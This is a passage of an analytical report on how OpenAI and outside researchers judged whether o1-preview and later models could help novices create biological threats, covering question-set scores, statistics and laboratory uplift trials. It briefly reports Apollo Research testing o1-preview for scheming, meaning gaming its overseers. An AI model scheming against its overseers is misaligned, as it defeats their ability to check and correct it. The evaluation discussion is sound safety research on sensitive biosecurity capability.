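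The missing expert score on the Gryphon set matters because even experts may be unable to get full marks on a flawed exam. Righetti cites two well-known question sets for language models. Only 74% of the questions in one had an uncontroversially correct answer, and only 43% of the virology questions in the other were free of errors. If Gryphon's questions had similar problems, o1-preview's 69% might already have been an expert's score. The baselines OpenAI published in January 2025 partly support this, since 69% is above the 80th-percentile expert's score but below the experts' consensus score.

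An average score can also hide a model's strength on a particular pathogen. Righetti notes that a model scoring in the sixties might answer about 90% of the questions correctly for one pathogen and 40% for another. That would matter because an attacker needs only one pathogen.

He concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High, and he didn't know whether OpenAI could either. He did not claim that the rating was wrong. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough for outsiders to check its reasoning, which other companies had not done.

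### What a better set-up might have changed

A model has clearly failed a test only if no reasonable change to the test would have let it pass. The experts who took Cloning Scenarios had specialised DNA software. They also broke each problem into smaller ones, whereas o1-preview had to solve the whole problem at once, with no follow-up questions. A novice could have worked through a problem with the model piece by piece, or asked it how to use the software.

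Evidence is mixed on whether this would have helped. Righetti cites a pilot study in which the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models such software and found no clear effect on the cloning questions. In December, however, the full o1 matched the experts when it had tools and the institute took its most frequent answer. US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary, and o1 was a newer model than o1-preview. Still, the widest gap between OpenAI's models and the experts had closed within three months of the September card.

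Righetti also objected that OpenAI had not forecast how much better o1-preview might do once people learned to use it. He cited a Google security team that, several months after GPT-4 Turbo's release, used an elaborate set-up to raise the model's scores on a cyberattack test from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task. Anthropic had published such a forecast for Claude 3. The model had crossed none of the company's warning thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that it would cross one within three months.

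OpenAI's beta framework limited the deployment of any model that had reached High before mitigation or that OpenAI forecast would reach it. OpenAI needed a forecast to apply the second condition, but the card doesn't contain one for biology.

Changing how a test is scored can greatly change the result, even without new software. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a test of AI research on which Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. That test was not about biology, but if biology scores could rise as much, it would be hard to call most low scores a clear failure.

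In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler argues that companies should train versions of a model to be as good as possible at a particular dangerous task, and test those. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that public reports left it unclear whether the company was doing it. OpenAI's *o1 system card* lists custom training among its methods, but its biology results do not include a version of o1-preview trained for biology. OpenAI ran a test of this kind on its open model gpt-oss in 2025, and METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined the method.

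### GPT-4o's score near zero

Righetti found two results that seem to undermine rule-out tests altogether, because GPT-4o helped novices do well on long-form questions but apparently failed such questions by itself. In August, on his reading of OpenAI's chart, novices scored 20–30% with only the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. In September, OpenAI gave long-form questions to GPT-4o alone, and it may have scored as low as 0%.

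If the questions and the grading were the same both times, even a clear failure by a model working alone doesn't show that it can't help a beginner. The novices might have supplied what GPT-4o lacked. Righetti cautions that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading between the two reports, and that the company doesn't say whether it did.

Refusals are another possible explanation. OpenAI's September chart labels the model only "GPT-4o", so it may have been a version with safety training. In February 2025, safety-trained models scored 0% on OpenAI's long-form questions for every stage after ideation because they refused to answer.

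Ignorance seems the least likely explanation for the near-zero score, because biologists had judged answers from a version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse to be about as accurate as those of some of the best experts with internet access. The contrast therefore probably exaggerates how much the novices added. If a score near zero can come from refusals or a very strict rubric, OpenAI has to rule out those causes before it can treat a low score as evidence of inability.

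### How much a pass or a fail is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why o1-preview's results left so much room for disagreement. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be High or Medium. A High model reaches expert level on a certain test 90% of the time, and a Medium model does so 70% of the time. The second figure is high because a Medium model is supposed to know a lot already. Since the starting odds are even, they cancel out, and the probability that the model is High becomes

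after a pass: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

after a fail: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%

Models usually pass these tests whether or not they are High, so a pass hardly changes the estimated chance that a model is High. A fail changes the estimate more, but still leaves a one-in-four chance that the model is High.

A test's difficulty affects which result is informative. The next table adds an easier and a harder test, again with invented numbers and even starting odds.

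| Test | High model reaches expert level | Medium model reaches expert level | Chance of High after a pass | Chance of High after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 99% | 70% | 59% | 3% |
| Original | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Harder | 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |

Failing the easier test almost rules out High, because a High model would rarely fail it. This is the reason for Righetti's first condition. Passing the harder test is stronger evidence that a model is High, but half of all High models fail it, so failing it is only weak evidence against High.

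o1-preview passed ProtocolQA, which resembles the easier test, and failed Cloning Scenarios, which resembles the harder one. OpenAI got the less informative result in both cases. If the results were independent, someone who started with a 50% probability that the model was High would end at about 47%.

Someone who started at 5% would end at about 4%. The tests would therefore barely change either person's estimate, and their disagreement about o1-preview would come from their earlier beliefs about novices and laboratories. OpenAI's argument based on hands-on skill did not depend on the three scores either.

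### Scores that overstate the danger

Good scores can also be misleading. Written tests don't measure manual skill, so a model could beat experts on all of them and still fail to help a beginner complete an experiment.

A model may also have seen published questions, such as those in ProtocolQA, during training. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on deep research that online discussion might have contaminated even the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, although it found little sign of an effect.

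These are good reasons not to rate a model High on written scores alone, but they don't make a high score evidence for a lower rating. If a test provides little evidence about practical help, OpenAI needs other evidence that the model doesn't provide it.

It is also unclear whether the tests measure a common ability. Igor Ivanov, whom OpenAI's *deep research* card credits with BioLP-Bench, pointed out in reply to Righetti that tests of apparently similar skills gave inconsistent results. GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48%, but on BioLP-Bench, also a troubleshooting test, GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude, 17% to 7.1%. Ivanov thought nobody knew why the results differed.

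Righetti answered that the results look more consistent when compared with experts' scores. Experts got 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-Bench, and o1-preview got 81% and 36%, so BioLP-Bench may be about twice as hard. Ivanov doubted that the two groups of experts were comparable. His experts for BioLP-Bench were graduate students, because his budget was limited, while ProtocolQA's were PhD-level scientists.

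Righetti's answer works well for o1-preview but doesn't fully explain Ivanov's example, because a harder test should lower both models' scores but wouldn't necessarily separate them so much. Chance may explain some of the gap, especially as BioLP-Bench draws on so few protocols. On ProtocolQA, a 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so GPT-4o may really have been well ahead on that test too.

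A company that relies on one or two tests could reach a different verdict if it chose different ones. OpenAI's September card did not report BioLP-Bench, on which o1-preview scored within two points of the expert score.

### Other critics and OpenAI's position

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Righetti. The closest thing to a reply is a set of remarks about the full o1 by an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Zvi Mowshowitz collected them in December 2024 in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, which complains that OpenAI tested an earlier, weaker version than the one it released.

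Roon confirmed that OpenAI had run the preparedness tests on an earlier version, which was worse at following instructions. Roon attributed this to rapid progress, which meant writing more of these reports, and added that the tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what the models could do.

That explanation makes the problem worse, because a safety assessment has to cover the version people will use. Testing a weaker version for an advertisement would only undersell the product. Mowshowitz objected more generally that judging safety requires an upper bound on what the model can do. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer when he published two days later.

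Even so, Mowshowitz would have been surprised if o1 had turned out to be High. He worried that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a later model Medium when it was really High.

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* describes releasing models step by step and monitoring their use as important for understanding them, so the company might have defended its tests by arguing that testing continues after release. That makes sense for abilities that ordinary users soon reveal, such as programming, but it is much less reassuring for weapons, because very few people would try to make one, they would hide it, and the first clear evidence might be an attack. OpenAI can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but Righetti noted that the September card did not discuss what would happen if someone stole the model.

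OpenAI may also have had better evidence than it published. The September card lists several biology and chemistry tests that OpenAI ran without reporting the results. But all of them seem to have tested the model alone, so they probably had the same limitations.

Another passage in that card describes how Apollo Research, an outside group, tested o1-preview for scheming, in which a model games its overseers to reach a goal. Apollo's team wrote that it "subjectively believes" o1-preview could not cause a catastrophe this way, but added that current tests were not designed to rule it out definitively. OpenAI could similarly have written that it considered High unlikely, given the difficulty of laboratory work, but that its tests had not settled the question. Instead it wrote that the models "do not enable non-experts", which sounds like a finding.

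The same gap reappeared with o3. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025), which implies that o3 had not. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI had not explained why o3 fell short of High. By his account, o3 did well on one of the four biology tests in its report and matched or beat human experts on the other three, so the results didn't rule out a dangerous capability.

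He overstated the scores, because o3 still scored below the median expert on the open-ended ProtocolQA. But he was right that OpenAI hadn't explained how it got from the scores to the rating. He found the same fault at Google DeepMind, which reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison.

The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues turns some of these complaints into requirements. It requires companies to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, predict how models will perform in the near future, and describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. A company could meet all of these requirements with a poor test, but readers could more easily see its flaws.

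### How far the harder tests met the objection

The open-ended ProtocolQA, which OpenAI reported in January 2025, came closest to meeting Righetti's two conditions. o1-preview and o1 scored about 23%, while the median PhD scientist scored 42%. The gap is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions, so both models clearly fell short of the expert standard.

It is debatable whether the test is clearly easier than helping a novice. It looks easier because the questions describe the symptoms, which a real coach would have to get from the beginner. But the typical PhD scientist got most of the answers wrong, and many of these scientists could presumably still teach a beginner. If someone who scores 42% can be a good coach, someone who scores 23% may be able to give some useful help. The best baseline would be the lowest score among people who can reliably coach a novice, but OpenAI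 did not measure it.

o1 did not clearly fail the virology questions or the Gryphon set, on both of which it had beaten an individual human baseline. These passes do not cancel the failure on ProtocolQA, because a model that can coach a novice ought to pass *every* relevant test that is easier than coaching. But they mean that the denial of High depended heavily on a single test, with one answer key.

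The scores may also understate what the models could do. On the open-ended ProtocolQA, OpenAI reported 23% for the o3-mini with safety training but 18% for the pre-mitigation version, which was supposed to show the model's maximum ability. Chance could explain the five-point difference.

OpenAI did not estimate in September 2024 how much o1-preview could have gained from a better set-up, but later results for a stronger model provide indirect evidence. In February 2025, OpenAI tested deep research, which ran on an early version of o3. It scored 28% on the open-ended ProtocolQA with web browsing and 27% without. On the Gryphon set, browsing raised its score from 68% to 72%. Internet access alone would therefore probably not have lifted o1-preview to expert level on either test.

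The deep research card also covers the other way a model can reach High, by helping an expert develop a novel threat. Specialists from the company Signature Science tried to get new ideas for biological threats from a version of the model that did not refuse. They found it meaningfully better than o1, but none of the 31 scenarios they analysed reached High, because the model could not give answers that were both novel and technically feasible. o1-preview very likely fell short of High too, since this stronger model did.

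Another group of experts judged that deep research would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat. They had used the model only a little and relied partly on OpenAI's test results, so their view is not independent of the tests. Their judgment still makes a Medium rating for o1-preview more plausible in retrospect, because deep research is the stronger model.

None of this was available when OpenAI released o1-preview, five months earlier, and the new question sets still tested the model without a novice.

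## What trials in real laboratories found

When OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, its laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos were still in development. Fifteen months later, four Los Alamos researchers published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot in which beginners used o1 at the bench. A far larger trial with newer models followed in February 2026. Both trials compared beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the internet. OpenAI did not have this comparison when it rated o1-preview's biological risk below High.

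### Ten beginners and o1

The Los Alamos researchers recruited ten colleagues with no wet-lab experience. They randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. The task, a common one in biology, was to get laboratory bacteria to produce a particular protein. It took three days, and people who failed could try once more. The researchers checked the samples for the protein with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass.

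| | o1 and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Protein confirmed | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which is easy to do by hand for so few people. Four of the ten finished on the first attempt. If o1 made no difference, the same four would have finished whichever group they were in, and only the random draw put three of them in the o1 group. There are 252 ways to pick five people out of ten. In 60 of them the o1 group gets exactly three of the four finishers, and in another 6 it gets all four:

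p = (60 + 6) / 252 ≈ 0.26

A model that gave no help would therefore do at least this well about one time in four. The other two rows are no evidence, because when an odd number of people succeed, one of two equal-sized groups must be ahead, and by chance it is the o1 group half the time.

With groups this small, hardly any result could have been statistically significant. The o1 group would have needed at least four more finishers than the other group, such as five against one.

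It is also unclear how much of the advice came from o1. The researchers encouraged participants to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, and OpenAI's deep research model ran on an early version of o3. If the mode used that model, some participants had help from a stronger model than the one OpenAI had rated.

OpenAI supplied access to ChatGPT, and two of its employees provided technical help, but Los Alamos paid for the research. The pilot differed from the study the laboratory had announced in July 2024, which was to use GPT-4o and include experts.

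### An easy task, with help

Too many people could do the pilot's task without the model, a problem the researchers call low resolving power. Three of the five people with only the internet eventually finished, which left little room for o1 to improve on their results. Even if all five people with o1 had finished within two attempts, the p-value would have been 0.22.

The researchers also helped people who got stuck. Specialists gave brief guidance before a second attempt and sometimes helped people write another prompt. This let the researchers watch more people attempt the later steps, but it makes the completion rates hard to interpret. Helping stuck beginners continue is much of what a dangerous model would have to do, and human experts did some of it for both groups. The researchers caution that the internet group's success rate does not reliably measure what beginners can do alone.

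The paper suggests making future tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples, ideally to the point where almost nobody in the control group succeeds.

They also doubt that significance tests suit this kind of study, because they think people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the model. As a rule of thumb for sample size, they propose one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up on the model after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the model group should have about 100 people, which gives some hope of seeing uplift that occurs 1% of the time.

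This argument is only partly convincing. Variation between people is a good reason to randomise and to recruit more of them, and it makes a comparison of two small groups less trustworthy whether or not anyone calculates a p-value. If a model enabled one person in 100 to succeed, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including such a person, and the researchers could not tell whether that person had needed the model. OpenAI's framework also required a choice between levels, and the release of a model could depend on it, which counts against the claim that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

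Their case for close observation is stronger. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could speak and watch video, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away with o1 and deep research, but people then complained of losing time sifting through long answers. A question set about protocols would probably not reveal either problem.

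### Eight weeks at Active Site

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Luca Righetti, who had argued that OpenAI's tests could not show whether o1-preview was High risk, is one of the paper's two senior authors.

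The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the random assignment. The researchers then blocked such models for the 76 people in the internet group, both on their devices and on the network. The other 77 could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added near the end. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous conversations. The researchers did not list o1 among the models.

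Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

| Share of people who succeeded | Internet only | With models | One-sided p-value |
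|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.33 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.29 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with models, so the trial's main outcome gives no sign that the models helped. The models' best result was in growing cells.

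That result narrowly missed significance. But among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, and the p-value fell to 0.025. This suggests that the models helped, but it is not conclusive. Excluding people who dropped out can make randomised groups less comparable, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks because they regarded each as a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction like the one OpenAI applied to its GPT-4 trial would have made this result non-significant too.

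The models also seem to have made people faster. Half of the model group had succeeded at growing cells by about day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, more people in the model group than in the internet group had reached that step. People who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually, and an attacker could keep working past eight weeks.

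The internet group's results also cast some doubt on OpenAI's argument about hands-on skill. People typically learn to grow cells from a mentor, since the work depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the beginners managed it with no teacher and no AI. Written and video instructions can evidently help many people complete at least some laboratory work, so a text model might do so too. But most beginners did not complete the whole sequence, because they failed at assembling DNA or producing the virus.

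### How large an effect the trial leaves open

The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

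n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the models. As in the calculation for GPT-4, z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. If models doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives

n = 6.18 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 250

The trial would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had. By the same formula, the smallest improvement it could reliably detect was a tripling, from 6.6% to about 20%.

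A larger trial would not be prohibitively expensive. METR, where Righetti works, puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench (METR, 2026). At the same cost per person, a trial with 500 participants would cost about $6 million. Staff time may be harder to find than money, since this trial occupied four people for over a year.

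A trial needs fewer participants if its tasks are of middling difficulty. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 20% to 40% takes only about 62 people per group. The Los Alamos researchers' advice to make the control group's success rate almost zero therefore works only if the model is expected to help a great deal. Their own task was too easy to show much, and Active Site's core sequence was too hard.

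The trial's results make the large improvement that many people had expected look very unlikely. Before the results were known, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecast success rates on the core tasks were 12% with the internet and 27% with models, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes a gain that large. It does not exclude a doubling of the success rate, because doubling the low rate that Active Site observed would be a gain of only 6.6 points.

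The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It accounted for differences in ability between participants and used the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it still seems the best available guess about the size of the effect. For the three core tasks together, the estimate from the same statistical model was a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, that implies a rate of about 9% with AI models, with a plausible range of 5% to 16%.

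Active Site's plain-language account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes with some confidence that AI had no large effect, and reports signs of a modest one. That seems right if "large" means something like a tripling of the number of people who can do this work. The trial can't exclude a doubling, which might also worry a government.

### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

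Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. That makes sense, because manual work is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, participants with access came to see the models as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that models would have helped.

Some participants may have used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model judge what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells. (The estimate was too imprecise to exclude a substantial benefit.)

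A reanalysis from November 2026 complicates one explanation for these results, that beginners lack the manual skill for laboratory work and text cannot help them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, reports how researchers from SecureBio and the policy research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on DNA assembly, the core task on which the models had seemed to help least.

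Before starting that task at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method. This step is done on a computer, and a model should be good at it. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded at the task. The other 44 appeared to have known what to do but failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right pieces and a suitable method. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

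Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They acknowledge that people who used the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 who got this far may also have been the more capable participants. Still, if all 60 people who requested any materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This calculation is optimistic, but it shows how much the result might have changed with better advice, even if no one's lab technique had improved.

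The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The 2025 result may therefore not hold for beginners using newer text models, but a new trial would have to show whether the better advice produces more successes.

### Similar models on written and computer tasks

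The study by Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, also dates from February 2026 and used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. But its novices answered written questions and did computer tasks rather than doing laboratory work. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The study's headline figure, a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy with models, is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it roughly three and a half times as high. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, which would mean no difference.

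On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with models and 10% without them. Experts with the internet scored 31%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The exception was a molecular-biology test, on which experts scored 33%, novices with models 25%, and the best model alone 49%. The novices would have gotten about twice as many answers right by copying the best model. About half of the participants with models expressed uncertainty when the models gave different answers, and they had little knowledge to help them choose. On one broad set of difficult academic questions, however, novices with models beat every model run alone, so human involvement sometimes improved the results.

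Ten people without a scientific background did the study's written tests, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. The study therefore covers the written work of ten novices in some depth, but that is a narrow basis for claims about novices in general.

On a long task about designing a virology experiment, novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Both groups had received the key research paper, which probably removed much of the models' advantage. The researchers had also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human participants' version, so this is weak evidence. But it fits the idea that models help most when information is hard to find, and less once people have the right document.

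### From a score to a success at the bench

Three studies of virology can be compared. On SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who could consult several such models scored 28% on the same test, compared with 5% for novices without models and 22% for experts. In Active Site's laboratory trial, beginners with models of the same generation completed the core tasks no more often than beginners without them.

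A novice using a model can fail in two ways. They may not get or recognise the model's best answer, or they may have a good answer but be unable to carry it out. A test of the model alone misses both problems, and a written trial with people misses the second.

A written trial may also test the model more than it appears to, because a novice can paste in the model's answer. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the instructions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their participants' written answers often contained model-written text, and the novices who did so well in OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4o may have been doing much the same.

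The comparison measures this gap only roughly, because the two studies had different participants, tasks and time limits, and none of the written tests covered exactly what people did in the laboratory. The fairest way to measure it would be to have the same people write a plan and then carry it out. Even so, the gain was three and a half times on the written tests and perhaps 1.4 times in the laboratory, a large enough difference to justify caution about inferring laboratory ability from a question set.

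Proxy tests still have some use. The cloning mistakes at Active Site were in the models' own advice, which researchers can check without recruiting anyone. Active Site had chosen its models partly for their scores on the cloning questions from LAB-Bench, the set on which o1-preview had done badly in 2024. Models with good scores nonetheless gave bad advice to beginners, who described their problems less precisely than exam questions do. A better proxy might give models the vague, incomplete prompts that real beginners write.

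The Los Alamos researchers similarly recommend running a few large studies, finding the points at which models help or mislead people, and turning those points into tests for any later model. They estimate that a laboratory study takes weeks or months, too long to repeat for every new model.

Some newer tests use material closer to what a beginner struggling with an experiment would show a model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published figures tend to leave out. But the test measures how well an AI agent interprets the data, and a person would still have to act on that interpretation.

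### What the trials imply about o1 in 2024

Active Site's result gives some support to OpenAI's rating in hindsight. The best models in the trial were stronger than o1-preview, which was almost a year old by then. If they gave beginners at most a modest advantage, o1-preview probably gave no more. The reasoning is the same as in a rule-out test, except that it uses a stronger model instead of an easier task. This is better evidence against a High rating than anything OpenAI published in September 2024.

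How much better depends on how the definition of High is read. Read literally, it requires a model to enable anyone with basic training, but 73 of the 77 people with models failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Somebody else had already equipped their laboratory and separated the tasks for them, whereas an attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a workspace and join the steps together. On this evidence, even the 2025 models were a long way from High under the literal reading.

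If High means a substantial increase in the small number of beginners who succeed, the trial cannot show whether that threshold was met. Its estimates are consistent with models having doubled that number, and OpenAI had never said how large an increase would count as substantial. The researchers also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since people may get more out of the same models as they learn to use them. Still, o1-preview seems less likely to have doubled the number than its successors do.

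The Los Alamos pilot used o1, but it had only ten participants and an easy task, so it can't support a conclusion either way. Zhang and colleagues measured a large gain, but that doesn't show that OpenAI rated o1 too low. Their models were also newer than o1, and they call it an open question whether the gain carries over to a laboratory.

Both laboratory studies also enrolled only beginners and gave them tasks that biologists already know how to do. They therefore provide no evidence about the Medium rating or the novel-threat route to High, both of which concern help for experts.

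## Treating a model as High when tests cannot exclude it

Laboratory trials will often finish too late to inform a model's rating, as those at Los Alamos and Active Site did for o1. A company can decide in advance how to treat a model in the meantime. Under a precautionary rule, it applies the safeguards for High whenever it cannot rule out that the model has reached that level.

The precautionary rule matters only when the evidence is unclear. With or without it, a model needs High safeguards if a trial shows that beginners can create a threat with its help, and doesn't need them if it clearly fails much easier tasks. Between these extremes, a company would ordinarily release the model without extra safeguards unless somebody showed that it was dangerous. The rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that the model is not High or treat it as High.

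Nobody can exclude High with certainty, so the rule also needs a limit on how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose p is the chance that the model is High, L is the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C is what the safeguards cost. They are worth applying if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If L is 50 times C, the company should apply the safeguards once p exceeds 2%. In an earlier example with invented numbers, two people saw o1-preview's test results, and one put the chance that it was High at about 47% while the other put it at about 4%. Both estimates are above 2%, so the two would agree that the company should apply the safeguards, even though they disagree about the model. If L were only 10 times C, the limit would be 10%, and only the first person would favor applying them.

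### How OpenAI came to use the rule

In February 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices and expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future", but it still rated deep research Medium. The evidence was question sets and the opinions of outside experts, and OpenAI did not specify which tests had prompted the warning.

Two months later, OpenAI changed the definition of High. A model now reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the model's help is compared with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a model could avoid a High rating just because rival models already offered the same help. OpenAI also moved novel threats up to Critical, so High now concerns only novices.

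OpenAI also changed its condition for releasing a High model. Safeguards must now "sufficiently minimize" the risk, whereas before they had to bring the model's score down to Medium. The new condition suits a precautionary decision better because OpenAI can judge the safeguards without knowing the model's true risk level.

In the main text of the new framework, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding. This is the closest the main text comes to a precautionary rule. But the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is not High if its automated test scores stay below the thresholds for those tests.

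The group reached that conclusion about o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released a day after the date on the new framework. The biology evidence in the models' system card (OpenAI, 2025) consists of four question sets. OpenAI repeated its warning that its models were on the cusp of High. A version of o3 with web browsing and no refusals scored 43% on the open-ended ProtocolQA, one point above the median expert, though OpenAI later removed additional contaminated answers, which lowered the score.

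In June, OpenAI argued that it was not "acceptable to wait and see" whether a biological attack occurred before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It was still investing in laboratory trials but did not wait for them before adding protections. Early versions of these protections were already running on o3, which OpenAI still considered below High.

### The decision on ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can search the web, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) announced that the company would treat the agent as High, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

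No single test result required treating the agent as High. It scored above 20% at every stage of the long-form questions, but so did o3 with browsing. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. On the open-ended ProtocolQA, it had the best score of the models tested but was below the median scientist. It also scored below the experts' consensus on the Gryphon set.

SecureBio, an outside tester, gave the agent ten very difficult questions that required searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which probably exaggerates the difference.

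Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help users substantially, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgment, and the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. By itself, this feedback seems closer to the old definition of Medium than to that of High.

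OpenAI seems to have based its decision on the trend. It reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over the High threshold. This concern is reasonable, because a company that compares each model only with its predecessor might never notice that a model had crossed the threshold. But it doesn't show where the threshold is, and much the same argument would have applied to o3 three months earlier. OpenAI may simply have become less willing to accept uncertainty about whether a model was High.

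OpenAI ran a controlled comparison with people to test ChatGPT agent's safeguards. Contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, took two one-hour written quizzes. They could use ordinary resources such as search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. The agent's safeguards were on, so the results are weak evidence of what the underlying model could do.

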